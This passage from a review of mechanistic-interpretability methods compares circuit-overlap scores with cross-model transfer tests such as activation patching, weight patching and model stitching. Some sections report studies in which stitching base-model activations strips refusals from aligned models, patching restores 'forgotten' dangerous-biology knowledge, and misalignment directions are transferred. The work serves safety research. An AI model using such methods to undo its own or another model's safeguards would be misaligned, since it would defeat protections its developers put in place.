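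In every model above 70 million parameters, adding the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions instead also closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit. Two different sets of edges could thus close the same gap, as one would expect from redundancy. The researchers also moved activations at the final position from one prompt to another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

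Whole circuits transferred less evenly. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the two rarer bands had 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits for the two more common bands had only 72% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the rare-word circuits had more edges. A second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, supports that explanation, because rare-word circuits were not consistently larger there and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Edges found for one band again helped the others 94 to 99% as much.

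A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points for a band's own edges also remained on the copying task. It disappeared when the researchers replaced activations with zeros instead of values from other prompts. But zeroing left the three largest models close to chance, where such a small difference would be hard to see, so a slight specialisation is still possible.

### A case with two real mechanisms

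To check that these tests can detect a difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came after it, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but spared the memorised answers, and disabling the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse.

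The researchers then ran the same search and the same tests on these six models:

| | Pythia, different word frequencies | Small models, different rules |
|---|---|---|
| J between repeated runs for one condition | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| J between conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Benefit of one condition's edges to another, relative to their own | 81 to 97% | −6% |

J did fall when the mechanisms differed, but the drop can only be seen by comparison with repeated runs. In Pythia-1.4B, J between bands was 0.37, which seems low on its own but is close to the 0.39 from two runs for the same band.

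The control is an easy case because one mechanism uses attention heads and the other uses MLP blocks, which is about as large a difference as a transformer allows. Two mechanisms that use the same heads in different ways would be harder to detect. ACDC also kept or removed each edge for all token positions at once, and it did not distinguish features inside components. If a head received different signals for rare and common words, as Franco and colleagues found for different name orders, these circuits would not show it. The evidence also comes from only one model family and two simple tasks.

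### Testing edges or whole components

Whether a circuit looks faithful depends partly on which edges the test leaves active. An edge-level test keeps only the edges the search selected, while a component-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, including edges the search discarded.

For the edges common to all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B, Bayat Makou and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 12% at the edge level and about 97% at the component level. The inflation was smaller in the other models, but always at least 22 points. A component-level test could therefore make two incomplete circuits look complete, or make a circuit seem to transfer when most of its accuracy came from unselected edges.

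Component-level tests are reasonable for a claim about which heads matter. They are too lenient for a claim about how the heads connect, since two circuits with the same components but different wiring can get the same score. Scores can also depend on how a test disables everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that apparently minor changes in ablation method could alter faithfulness scores considerably.

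### Searching for a second circuit

ACDC found different circuits incidentally, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched for them deliberately in GPT-2 small. Its method trains a switch on each edge to find a small set of edges that performs the task while all other edges carry zeros. It then searches again with a penalty for reusing the same edges.

On the name task, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, for a J of 0.04. Random sets of those sizes would share about 46, so the overlap was roughly twice the chance level, though still tiny. Results for other tasks were similar. In the table, the last column gives the J expected if each circuit had drawn the same number of components at random:

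| Task | Accuracy of the two circuits | J for edges | J for components | Chance J for components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a name | 100%, 100% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| "Herself" or "himself" | 96%, 95% | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| "Herself" or "themselves" | 98%, 91% | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| "These eyes" or "these eye" | 100%, 96% | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Completing Python documentation | 99%, 100% | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

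Across all nine sets of prompts, J was 0.04 to 0.11 for edges and 0.49 to 0.93 for components. One could therefore describe the same two circuits as almost unrelated by counting edges, or as largely the same by counting components. But the component overlap is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because each circuit touched more than half of the model's components.

The penalty explains part of the low edge overlap. When Chen and colleagues changed only the random seed, pairs of circuits had a J of 0.19 to 0.26. Twenty searches on the name task with the penalty produced circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6%, but of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all of them.

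These circuits only had to prefer the right answer to one wrong one, which is a weak requirement. In another experiment, the researchers used a different search method and varied what the circuits had to reproduce. When a circuit only had to get the name right, the lowest J between two runs was 0.06. When it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest J was 0.34, evidently because a stricter definition of the behaviour leaves fewer ways to produce it.

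The paper also includes a theorem based on a counting argument. A large network has so many possible circuits that, if their effects are roughly additive, some very different ones must have nearly the same effect on the output. The theorem shows that these circuits match each other, but it is an assumption that they also match the full model.

### Every circuit in a small network

In a tiny network, one can list all the circuits instead of searching for a few. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every test input when the rest of the network was removed. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched each neuron's activations. The average circuit had 536 valid descriptions of this kind.

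Starting from the algorithm did not identify a single mechanism either. The researchers wrote down two ways to compute XOR from simpler gates, then looked for neurons whose activations behaved like the intermediate steps, including when they swapped in activations from other inputs. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with a total of 159 possible ways to assign their steps to neurons.

Larger networks had more valid explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of combined circuits and descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. A language model performs very many tasks, so it may have less spare capacity per task than these networks. But the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten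 zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Several mechanisms or parts of one?

One could object that all these circuits are pieces of a single mechanism, since the XOR network performs one fixed sequence of operations on each input, however many descriptions fit it. Bayat Makou and colleagues accept part of this objection. Their results directly support the claims that the search is unstable and that no single minimal circuit exists. They regard independent pathways within the model as possible but unproven.

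Ablation can help to decide whether a model has two independent mechanisms for a task. If it did, it would still perform the task after losing either one and fail only without both. But when Chen and colleagues removed the first of their two name circuits and left the rest of GPT-2 small running, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. Their search rewarded circuits whose removal broke the task, which biased it towards this result. ACDC had no such reward, and removing a single circuit from the Pythia models still left accuracy at 0% in 69 of 75 cases.

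The second circuit works perfectly alone but fails with most of the model around it, perhaps because other edges push towards the wrong name. Those edges carry zeros when the circuit runs alone, but some 31,000 of them are active when only the first circuit is missing. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this kind of problem "context distortion", meaning that disabling the rest of a model changes the inputs to the components that remain. They compared circuits of equal size from four search methods on four language-model tasks. In 13 to 24% of pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed less often with the full model's answers on new prompts. They selected 100 of these errors for study, and restoring some of the model's normal signals reversed 96 of them. Their measure of agreement also involved replacing activations outside the circuit,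 so it doesn't directly show what the intact model does.

A circuit can be sufficient in isolation without being the mechanism the model normally uses. In an extreme example from Chen and colleagues, a circuit with three edges gets 87% of names right. It runs from the input through the first MLP block to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. The values determine what a head writes, while the queries and keys determine where it attends. Nothing from the prompt reaches this head's queries and keys, so it presumably averages over all positions. Other researchers have found that the head suppresses tokens that appeared earlier in the text. If it does so here, it would suppress "John", which appears twice, more than "Mary", which appears once. The circuit would then get the right answer by counting, whereas the full model has far more information to use.

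The objection is largely right about what these studies found, but it does not justify inferring different mechanisms from low overlap. If two circuits with a J of 0.04 are parts of one mechanism, then a value that low is compatible with a shared mechanism.

Low overlap can also accompany a real difference, even within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods average scores over all the prompts for a task and return one circuit, so they would miss it if a model handled some prompts differently from others. An experiment with the three-edge circuit hints at such a difference. When Chen and colleagues prohibited those edges during the search, they still found good circuits for each order of the names separately, but none with accuracy above 80% for both orders together. This fits Franco and colleagues' finding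 that GPT-2 small's circuits for the two orders form separate groups.

### From one model to two

All of this evidence comes from comparing circuits within a single model, but it also applies to comparisons between two models. If the same search on the same model can return circuits with a J of 0.39, then a J of 0.39 between a base model and its tuned version is not evidence that their mechanisms differ.

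The finding that different-looking circuits within one model do the same thing does not carry over to a comparison of two models. Within one model, both circuits come from the same weights, and either can be run on the other's prompts. Two models have different weights, so a low J between them may reflect a real change. For instance, fine-tuning might weaken one of two redundant paths and strengthen the other, so that the model runs the same algorithm in a different place. Fine-tuning might instead teach the model a new algorithm, and J could be equally low in both cases.

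For a base model and its tuned version, one can at least test whether the low overlap comes from the search method. Chen and colleagues penalised edges from an earlier circuit, but one could instead reward the search in the tuned model for reusing edges from the base model's circuit. If this search finds a faithful circuit made mostly of those edges, the original overlap was low because of which circuit the first search returned. The reward would also produce some overlap between unrelated mechanisms, so the search should be repeated as a control with edges from the base model's circuit for another task. Even a successful search would show only that the tuned model can still perform the task with the old connections, because a circuit that works in isolation may not be the one the model uses.

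## Tests that transfer a computation between models

An overlap score compares two lists without putting anything from one model into the other. In a functional transfer test, researchers take something from one model (the donor), use it in another (the receiver), and check whether the behaviour carries over. They can transfer a list of components, a direction, activations or weights. The tests below run roughly from the weakest, where the receiver uses only a list from the donor, to the strongest, where it continues from the donor's entire internal state.

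### Running the donor's circuit in the receiver

The simplest test transfers only the names of components. Researchers find a circuit $S_A$ in the donor, model A, then disable everything outside the same-numbered components in the receiver, model B. The score is the circuit's faithfulness in B, in its simplest form:

$$\frac{F(B \text{ with only } S_A)}{F(B)},$$

where $F$ is accuracy or another measure of performance. They can also disable only $S_A$ in B, to test whether B needs those components.

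Prakash and colleagues used the first version to test Llama-7B's 72-head circuit for tracking which object is in which box. In Goat-7B, which was fine-tuned from Llama-7B on arithmetic, the circuit alone answered 73% of the questions correctly. The whole of Goat-7B answered 82% correctly and the whole of Llama-7B 66%, so the circuit with tuned weights did better than the full original model. Some of this improvement may come from outside the 72 heads, because the researchers left every MLP block running.

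Passing this test means that the same locations are sufficient in both models, but the components there could still do different jobs. The AND and XOR models would both pass perfectly, since each needs only neurons a and b. The random control was also rather easy to beat. Guessing among the seven boxes would give 14% accuracy, but the random circuits got almost nothing right, so they had evidently broken the model. A circuit for an unrelated task would be a harder comparison, because it would probably include heads that keep the model working in general.

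### Applying a direction from one model to another

Researchers can also transfer a direction in activation space. They record the donor's activations at one layer, average them separately over responses with and without the behaviour, and subtract. They then remove the resulting direction $v_A$ from the receiver's activations $h_B$:

$$v_A = \bar h_A^{\text{with}} - \bar h_A^{\text{without}}, \qquad h_B \;\to\; h_B - \frac{h_B \cdot v_A}{v_A \cdot v_A}\, v_A .$$

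If removing $v_A$ from the receiver makes the behaviour disappear, the receiver depended on a direction that marks the same behaviour in the donor. Adding a multiple of $v_A$ tests whether the direction can also produce the behaviour.

Much of the interest in this test comes from work on emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir, who use such directions to score heads, cite earlier work that found similar directions in independently fine-tuned models and changed behaviour by intervening along them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews evidence of this kind. In one fine-tuned model, removing the direction at every layer lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. But all the models in that work were fine-tuned from a single checkpoint, so the similarity is between updates to a common starting point and might not extend to models with different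 ancestors.

The removed direction was also nearly orthogonal to the single direction along which the fine-tuning update added its output (cosine similarity 0.04). Taking the removed direction out of the update itself lowered misalignment only from 17% to 13%. Later layers presumably turned the update's output into the removed direction. Two models could thus share this direction but arrive at it through different updates, so a successful transfer is better evidence of a shared intermediate result than of shared steps.

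### Patching activations from one model into another

Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching, in which the replacement comes from a different model on the same prompt. The experimenter runs the donor, saves the output of a component or group of components $c$, and inserts it at the same place while running the receiver. The recovery ratio expresses the change as a share of the gap between the models:

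$$R(c) = \frac{F(B \text{ with } c \text{ from } A) - F(B)}{F(A) - F(B)}.$$

A ratio of 0 means the patch made no difference, and a ratio of 1 means the receiver reached the donor's level. The ratio is negative if the patch makes the receiver worse, and above 1 if the receiver outperforms the donor.

Llama-7B's circuit for the box task has four groups of heads. One gathers information around the first mention of the box, another detects the position of the right object, and a third passes that position to the end of the prompt. The last group, the "Value Fetcher" heads, uses the position to find the object and copies it to the output. Prakash and colleagues patched each group from two arithmetic-tuned models into Llama-7B. Patching the Value Fetcher heads alone closed the 16-point gap in accuracy, for a recovery ratio of about 1. Patching the heads that pass on the position also raised Llama-7B's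 accuracy substantially.

Patching the Value Fetcher heads has the larger effect, but it is weaker evidence about how Llama-7B works, because these heads' output already contains the answer and Llama-7B only has to turn it into a word. When the patch supplies the position instead, Llama-7B's own Value Fetcher heads have to use another model's signal to find the object, which is better evidence that the two models share this step. Prakash and colleagues note that the patches would have failed if the tuned models had encoded this information in a different subspace or at a different scale.

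A small gap makes the ratio imprecise. With 500 prompts, the size of their main evaluation, an accuracy of 82% has a sampling error of nearly two points. If the ratio's denominator is 16 points, that error shifts the ratio by about 0.1.

*Function vectors as a model diffing tool* applies the same idea to a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave safe answers to 3 of 36 held-out medical questions, and the clean model it came from gave 30. Pasting the clean model's activations for 17 heads into the fine-tuned model raised the number to 27, which closed 24/27 of the gap, a recovery ratio of 0.89. Accuracy on easy science questions stayed at 100%. The ratio is a best case because a greedy search over 1,008 candidates chose the heads. With so few questions, a single answer changes it by 0.04.

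The recovery ratio is undefined if the two models perform equally well, which is common when researchers want to know whether they share a mechanism. They can then use two prompts. Let $F(x)$ measure how strongly the receiver, given prompt $x$, favours the answer to another prompt $x'$. One patches in the activation for $x'$, first from the donor and then from the receiver itself:

$$R'(c) = \frac{F(x;\, c_A(x')) - F(x)}{F(x;\, c_B(x')) - F(x)}.$$

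If $R'$ is 1, the donor's activation is as good as the receiver's own.

### Moving weights instead of activations

An activation patch gives the receiver the result of the donor's computation, while transplanting a component's weights makes the receiver do the computation itself, from its own inputs. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) moved the weights of single heads and neurons from instruction-tuned models into their base models. Open-ended answers are hard to score, so they measured how closely the base model's activation at a chosen layer matched a direction that represents the instruction in the tuned model. They divided the improvement in this match by the gap between the two models, as in the recovery ratio above, and calculated the same ratio for activation patches.

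For an instruction to write in capital letters, activation patching ranked heads in the middle layers highest, while weight patching ranked neurons in early layers highest, and the two top lists had little in common. Disabling a few of those heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them alone recovered little of it. Disabling the early neurons reduced performance more, and restoring them recovered much more of it. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads mostly collect and route a signal that the neurons produce.

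A top-k list based on ablation could therefore consist largely of routing heads. Two models might have identical lists even if one lacked the neurons that produce the signal.

Sun and colleagues average the ratio over prompts, which gives too much influence to prompts on which the models hardly differ. Suppose the gap is 0.50 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, and a patch recovers 0.20 and 0.02. The ratios are 0.4 and 2, which average 1.2, although the patch recovered only 43% of the total gap. Dividing the total recovery by the total gap avoids this problem.

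Testing every neuron exactly takes about 25 hours for a three-billion-parameter Llama on three consumer GPUs, and about 20 days for a 13-billion-parameter one. A gradient estimate takes 6 seconds for the smaller model and 28 seconds for the larger. It found 80% of the exact test's top 1,000 neurons in the smaller model but only 49% in the larger, so it is useful for choosing candidates but can't replace the exact test.

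### Stitching two models together

Model stitching joins the donor's early layers to the receiver's late layers. The stitched model is

$$B_{>l} \circ T \circ A_{\le l},$$

which means that the donor processes the input up to layer $l$, a connector $T$ converts its activations, and the receiver's remaining layers produce the output. A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same dimensions, so they may not need a connector. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, used none. They ran the base model up to a chosen layer, put its residual stream into the fine-tuned model at every token position, and repeated this for every word generated.

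They tested six pairs of base and aligned models on 100 harmful requests. The deeper the stitch, the less often the aligned models refused. The refusal rate fell to almost zero in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and by about half in three other models. The sixth, Qwen2.5-14B, changed least, but its base model already refused often. The refusal rate fell halfway to the base model's when the stitch was at about 31% of the depth in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, but only at about 88% in Tülu-3-8B. A stitch after the last layer would reproduce the donor, so a change that needs 88% of the donor's layers is weak evidence about the receiver. At 31%, more than two-thirds of the aligned model's layers still run but do not restore the refusals.

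Some of the apparent change in refusals is due to damage to the model. After a stitch at layer 10, Llama-2-7B refused 28% of the requests, down from 97%, but another 38% of its responses were gibberish or otherwise not real answers. Among the coherent responses, 45% were refusals.

A stitch can also reduce misaligned behaviour. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 35.6% of unrelated questions. When Sharma and Trivedi supplied the clean model's activations at layer 19, this fell to 13.5%, and at layer 20 to 5.0%. The medical advice improved less, scoring 46.5 out of 100 at layer 19 and 58.3 at layer 20, while the clean model scored 81.9. Apparently the two effects of the fine-tuning do not depend on exactly the same layers.

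Sharma and Trivedi point out that these experiments do not locate a behaviour precisely. If a stitch at layer 19 removes the behaviour, the relevant change may lie in the first 19 layers, or later layers may contribute but not enough to overcome the clean activations. The effect may also come from many layers together. Swapping in up to four consecutive base layers hardly affected refusal in Llama-2-7B, but swapping in layers 3 to 10 lowered the refusal rate to 33%. Stitching uses more of the donor than the other tests, so it is the least informative about individual components.

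### What transfer adds to overlap

The Jaccard index, J, is symmetric, but a transfer between two models can succeed in one direction and fail in the other. Sharma and Trivedi also ran the reverse stitch, with the fine-tuned model's early layers and the base model's late ones. Refusal in Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu-3-8B changed at similar depths in both directions, but emergent misalignment changed at different depths. The clean model's early layers were enough to remove it, whereas installing it in the clean model took most of the fine-tuned model's layers.

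Removing a behaviour from the receiver is usually easier than installing it. A donor that lacks the behaviour may remove it just because later layers no longer get some input they need, which doesn't show how the behaviour works. To install the behaviour, the donor's contribution must produce it inside the receiver. A claim that two models share a mechanism therefore needs transfers that install the behaviour, preferably in both directions.

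Transfer tests can also contradict an overlap score. J between the Llama-7B and Goat-7B circuits for the box task was at most 0.41, yet Llama-7B's circuit recovered most of Goat-7B's performance, and the activation patches between the two models worked. The AND and XOR models show the opposite: their top-2 sets are identical, but the AND model's weights fail in the XOR model.

### Failure caused by different coordinates

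A failed transfer is harder to interpret than a successful one. Suppose a single head supplies the answer in each of two models. In model A, the head writes the answer into the first of two coordinates, and later layers read it from there. Model B does the same with the second coordinate. The head ranks first in both models, so J@1 is 1. Patching A's head into B has no effect, because B's later layers read the second coordinate, which A's head leaves at zero. If one swaps the coordinates first, the patch works perfectly.

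Fine-tuned models usually keep enough of their parent's coordinates for direct patching. Separately trained models generally don't, so they need a connector, which researchers train on examples while keeping both models fixed. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) observe in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that stitching models together this way can fail simply because training did not find a good mapping.

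### Connectors that make unlike models compatible

Smith and colleagues' main finding is that a connector can succeed even when the models it joins were trained on unrelated tasks. They trained one image classifier to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale and another to recognise plain patches of colour. They then joined the colour model's early layers to the digit model's late layers with a linear connector, trained to assign each colour to one of the ten digit classes. The stitched model scored 100% on the colours at every layer they tried, compared with the digit model's 99% on digits.

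They also ran the test without a donor. They generated random vectors in clusters, one per class, and connected them to a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Accuracy was below 5% when the vectors were stitched in before the first or second block of layers, 96.6% before the third, and 100% from the fourth on. The ImageNet model's accuracy on photographs was 76.1%.

A connector can do this because the donor, or the noise, has already sorted the inputs into groups, so the connector only has to map each group to a region that the receiver assigns to some class. Smith and colleagues also stitched a digit model to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This stitching also worked, especially in later layers.

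Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until it produces almost the same donor activations as the original. They train the connector on these synthetic images to reproduce the receiver's responses, then test it on ordinary images. If the two models rely on the same features, the receiver should respond to a synthetic image much as it does to the original, and the connector will learn a useful mapping. Otherwise, the receiver's response to the synthetic image may be unrelated to the original.

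Athanasiadis and colleagues tried this with a donor that had learned to classify pictures by a coloured pixel and a receiver that had learned from normal pictures. Under ordinary stitching, the two scored as highly similar in deep layers, even when the connector had to match the receiver's activations and not just the correct labels. Under the stricter test, similarity fell to chance, but it stayed higher for a donor that differed from the receiver only in its random initialization. They studied only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that there is no independent measure of true similarity to check the results against. Generating text that a language model cannot distinguish from a given sentence would also be harder, because words can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can.

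Nonlinear connectors make the problem much worse. Suppose the donor's activations at layer $l$ are different for every input, so that one could in principle work out the input from them. Then the connector

$$T = B_{\le l} \circ (A_{\le l})^{-1}$$

recovers the input and runs the receiver's own early layers on it. The stitched model is then identical to the receiver, whatever the donor computes. A sufficiently flexible connector would make this work even for an untrained donor.

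Researchers often match a network to an algorithm by learning a map that picks out, for example, the part of the network's activations that represents the order of two names. They swap that part between prompts and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with no limit on the map, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for it. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still produce every possible output.

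The theorem doesn't guarantee that one could learn such a map from data, but experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that learning one can be easy. On the task of choosing the right name, a nonlinear map gave perfect results on held-out prompts for Pythia models with random, untrained weights. It also matched the algorithm, though less accurately, to the trained versions of two small models that never learned the task. A linear map came close to a perfect score on the 410-million-parameter model only at the end of training. Linear maps are therefore more informative, but using them assumes that models encode the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

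### What patches can create or miss

Even without a connector, a patch can affect the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, mention this risk for patches that replace only part of an activation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first varies with the prompt, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, although later layers would respond if it changed. The activation is (0, 0) on one prompt and (2, 0) on another, and the output is the same for both. Patching only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the second prompt into the first gives (1, 1). The second coordinate is no longer 0, so the output changes.

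Between models, this can happen even when one replaces the whole activation. The donor may use the second coordinate, and the receiver may have inherited layers that respond to it even though the receiver never uses it. Sharma and Trivedi interpret their results similarly, suggesting that the fine-tuned layers can still process the base model's activations long after the model has stopped producing them. A successful patch then shows that the receiver can use the donor's signal, but not that it normally does. One can test this by checking whether the same signal varies in the receiver's own activations and whether removing it there impairs the behaviour.

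Patching one component at a time can also miss interactions. Let u be the output of an early head and d the output of a later head that normally copies it, so d = u. On the clean prompt both are 0. Consider two possible rules for the model's output:

| Intervention | u | d | u + d | u + d + 5u(d − u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the early head and let the later one respond | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch only the later head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
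| Patch the early head and hold the later one at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −4 |

Only the last intervention distinguishes the rules, and standard single-component patching does not include it. Kadu and colleagues calculated how many such differences would go undetected in an idealised model in which each component's output is a linear function of earlier ones. If the possible rules are polynomials of degree three or less and the model has two components, single-component patching cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions in which the rules can differ. With five components, the figure rises to 71.4%.

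In real language models the blindness was not total. But in 171 of 185 runs on three models, the interaction they predicted was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both components together. They also propose a direct check, which takes four runs:

$$[\,y(u',d') - y(u',d)\,] - [\,y(u,d') - y(u,d)\,].$$

Here $y$ is the output and a prime marks a replaced value. The result is zero if the later head's effect does not depend on the earlier head. For two connected heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit, it was only 2.62% of the later head's typical effect in the median run. This finding is exploratory, but it suggests that an interaction single-component patching could miss may still be small.

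All of these measurements are within single models. The four-run check would work equally well with replacements from a donor model, and it would show whether the recovery ratios of separate heads can be added. They might not be additive in a fine-tuned model whose heads have changed jointly.

### Controls for transfer

Two fine-tunes of one base model have largely the same activation space, so activations from one may work in the other whether or not the two share the mechanism in question. Random changes can't test for this, but they do show whether the receiver is reacting to any disturbance. Sharma and Trivedi ran several such controls on Llama-2-7B at layer 10:

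| What they changed | Refused | Complied | No real answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Base model's activations for the same prompt | 28% | 34% | 38% |
| Random noise as large as the difference between the models | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| That difference, rotated at random | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Base model's activations for unrelated text | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Average activation of the tuned model | 0% | 0% | 100% |

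The size of the disturbance doesn't explain the loss of refusals, which occurs only when the base model's activations come from the same prompt. Adding the average difference between the two models as a fixed direction also left refusal at 94%, so a test that transferred only this direction would have missed an effect that depends on the full activation at each token.

The donor may also supply the answer itself. Sharma and Trivedi studied models trained to forget dangerous biology. One of these models scored 26% on multiple-choice questions, about chance. When Sharma and Trivedi gave it the original model's activations at layer 6, it returned to roughly the original model's 70%. This doesn't prove that the forgetful model still had the knowledge, because the original model's early layers could have contributed it. They therefore also tested a direction computed from the forgetful model alone.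 It recovered part of the lost accuracy, so some of the knowledge had probably survived.

To rule out a common activation space as the explanation, one needs to patch from a sibling fine-tune that lacks the behaviour. Suppose a clean model gives misaligned answers 2% of the time and a misaligned fine-tune 32%. Patching ten selected heads from the misaligned model into the clean one raises its rate to 20%, a recovery ratio of 0.60. If patching the same heads from a harmless fine-tune raises the rate to 17%, most of the effect is unrelated to what made the first fine-tune misaligned. If it raises the rate only to 3%, the effect is specific to the misaligned model. Patching ten random heads from the misaligned model, matched by layer, then tests whether the selection of heads mattered.

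Researchers can also check whether the transferred components are specific to the task. Sun and colleagues restored 2,000 early neurons selected for one kind of instruction and tested the model on six kinds. Recovery was usually greatest for the kind used to select the neurons, but some of the benefit carried over to the others. That carryover would be the baseline for any claim about a single kind of instruction.

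Self-transfer tests the procedure. Patching a model's own activations back into it on the same prompt should change nothing, and any change points to an error in the code. A learned connector, however, can change the result. When Smith and colleagues stitched a digit model to itself, accuracy rose, so the connector was doing more than translating between coordinates. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests using a randomly initialised network as the donor to measure how much the connector learns on its own. If an untrained donor does nearly as well as the real one, the stitch is not evidence that the donor contributed the computation. A failed transfer from another model is also not evidence of a different mechanism if a connector trained from the receiver to itself performs badly too.

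## Studies that measured both overlap and transfer

Few studies report both an overlap score and a transfer test for the same circuits. Most of these studies compare tasks or inputs within one model, so "transfer" means running one task's circuit on another task's prompts. The evidence about two models comes from models fine-tuned from a common parent.

### Nine tasks in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues made an early comparison of overlap and transfer. For each of nine tasks, they took the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of GPT-2 small's performance. Three of the tasks involved completing a range or sequence with a larger number. Others included naming a capital's country and naming the category a word belongs to, such as "gems" for "diamonds". They measured the overlap between every pair of circuits with the Jaccard index, J, then tested transfer by running each circuit on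 the other tasks. A cross-task score of 1 means a circuit from another task does as well as the task's own.

Circuits with more overlap generally did better on each other's tasks. The correlation between overlap and cross-task faithfulness was 0.86 for nodes (heads and MLP blocks) and 0.83 for edges. Node overlap explained 74% of the variance in faithfulness, and adding edge overlap did not improve the prediction.

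Hanna and colleagues nevertheless advise against using overlap as a predictor. Circuits that share almost nothing will obviously fail on each other's tasks, and identical circuits will succeed, so the interesting cases lie in between. The circuits for categories and capitals had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. J is the same in both directions, so no formula based on J alone could predict both results. Two of the number tasks had a similar node overlap, 0.64, but their circuits worked well in both directions.

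The asymmetry probably comes largely from size, because the category circuit was much larger than the others. If it had 100 nodes and the capital circuit consisted of 58 of them, J would be 0.58. The category circuit would contain the whole capital circuit, but the capital circuit would lack 42 nodes that the category task might need. The category circuit also did moderately well on subject-verb agreement and on a gender-stereotype task, so part of its 0.61 may reflect its size and not a common mechanism. The same could happen with fine-tuned models. Two tuned models in the study by Prakash and colleagues had much larger circuits than their base model, so a tuned model's circuit might work in the base model just because it includes more heads.

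Hanna and colleagues also note that some edges, such as the one from the input to the first MLP block, matter far more than others. They suggest a measure that weights each edge by its importance, which would require researchers to publish the scores along with the circuits.

### Circuits of equal size

Circuit size can't explain every asymmetry. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences, in three models. Every circuit contained the top 5% of edges. The researchers ran both circuits from each pair on both variants, and counted a failure if the other variant's circuit performed worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise.

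| Outcome | Pairs of variants | Median J |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transferred | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transferred | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transferred | 7 | 0.45 |

Random sets of this size would have a J of about 0.03, so all three medians are far above chance. But a J of 0.55 is almost no help in predicting whether transfer will work in both directions or only one. The median for pairs that failed both ways is lower, but it comes from only seven pairs.

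Overlap was more informative in one series of prompts, which asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about the first to the eighth object in a list. J was 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth. Transfer weakened too, as the faithfulness of the circuit for the first position fell from 0.93 on its own prompts to 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

Successful transfer can also be misleading evidence of a shared mechanism. When the researchers searched for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a mix of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box, they found one with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The separate circuits for the two tasks scored −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's prompts, so the mixed circuit apparently combined two mechanisms. A base model's circuit could likewise work in a tuned model because it includes parts of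 a second mechanism that only the tuned model relies on.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a more extreme failure in GPT-2. It extracted a circuit with a target size of 826 edges for each of two sentences in the subject-verb agreement task, and the two circuits overlapped little. The second sentence's circuit worked fairly well on the first sentence, favouring the intended verb form by 0.26 in probability, compared with 0.34 for the first sentence's own circuit. But the first sentence's circuit favoured the wrong form by 0.22 on the second sentence.

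### String-editing circuits

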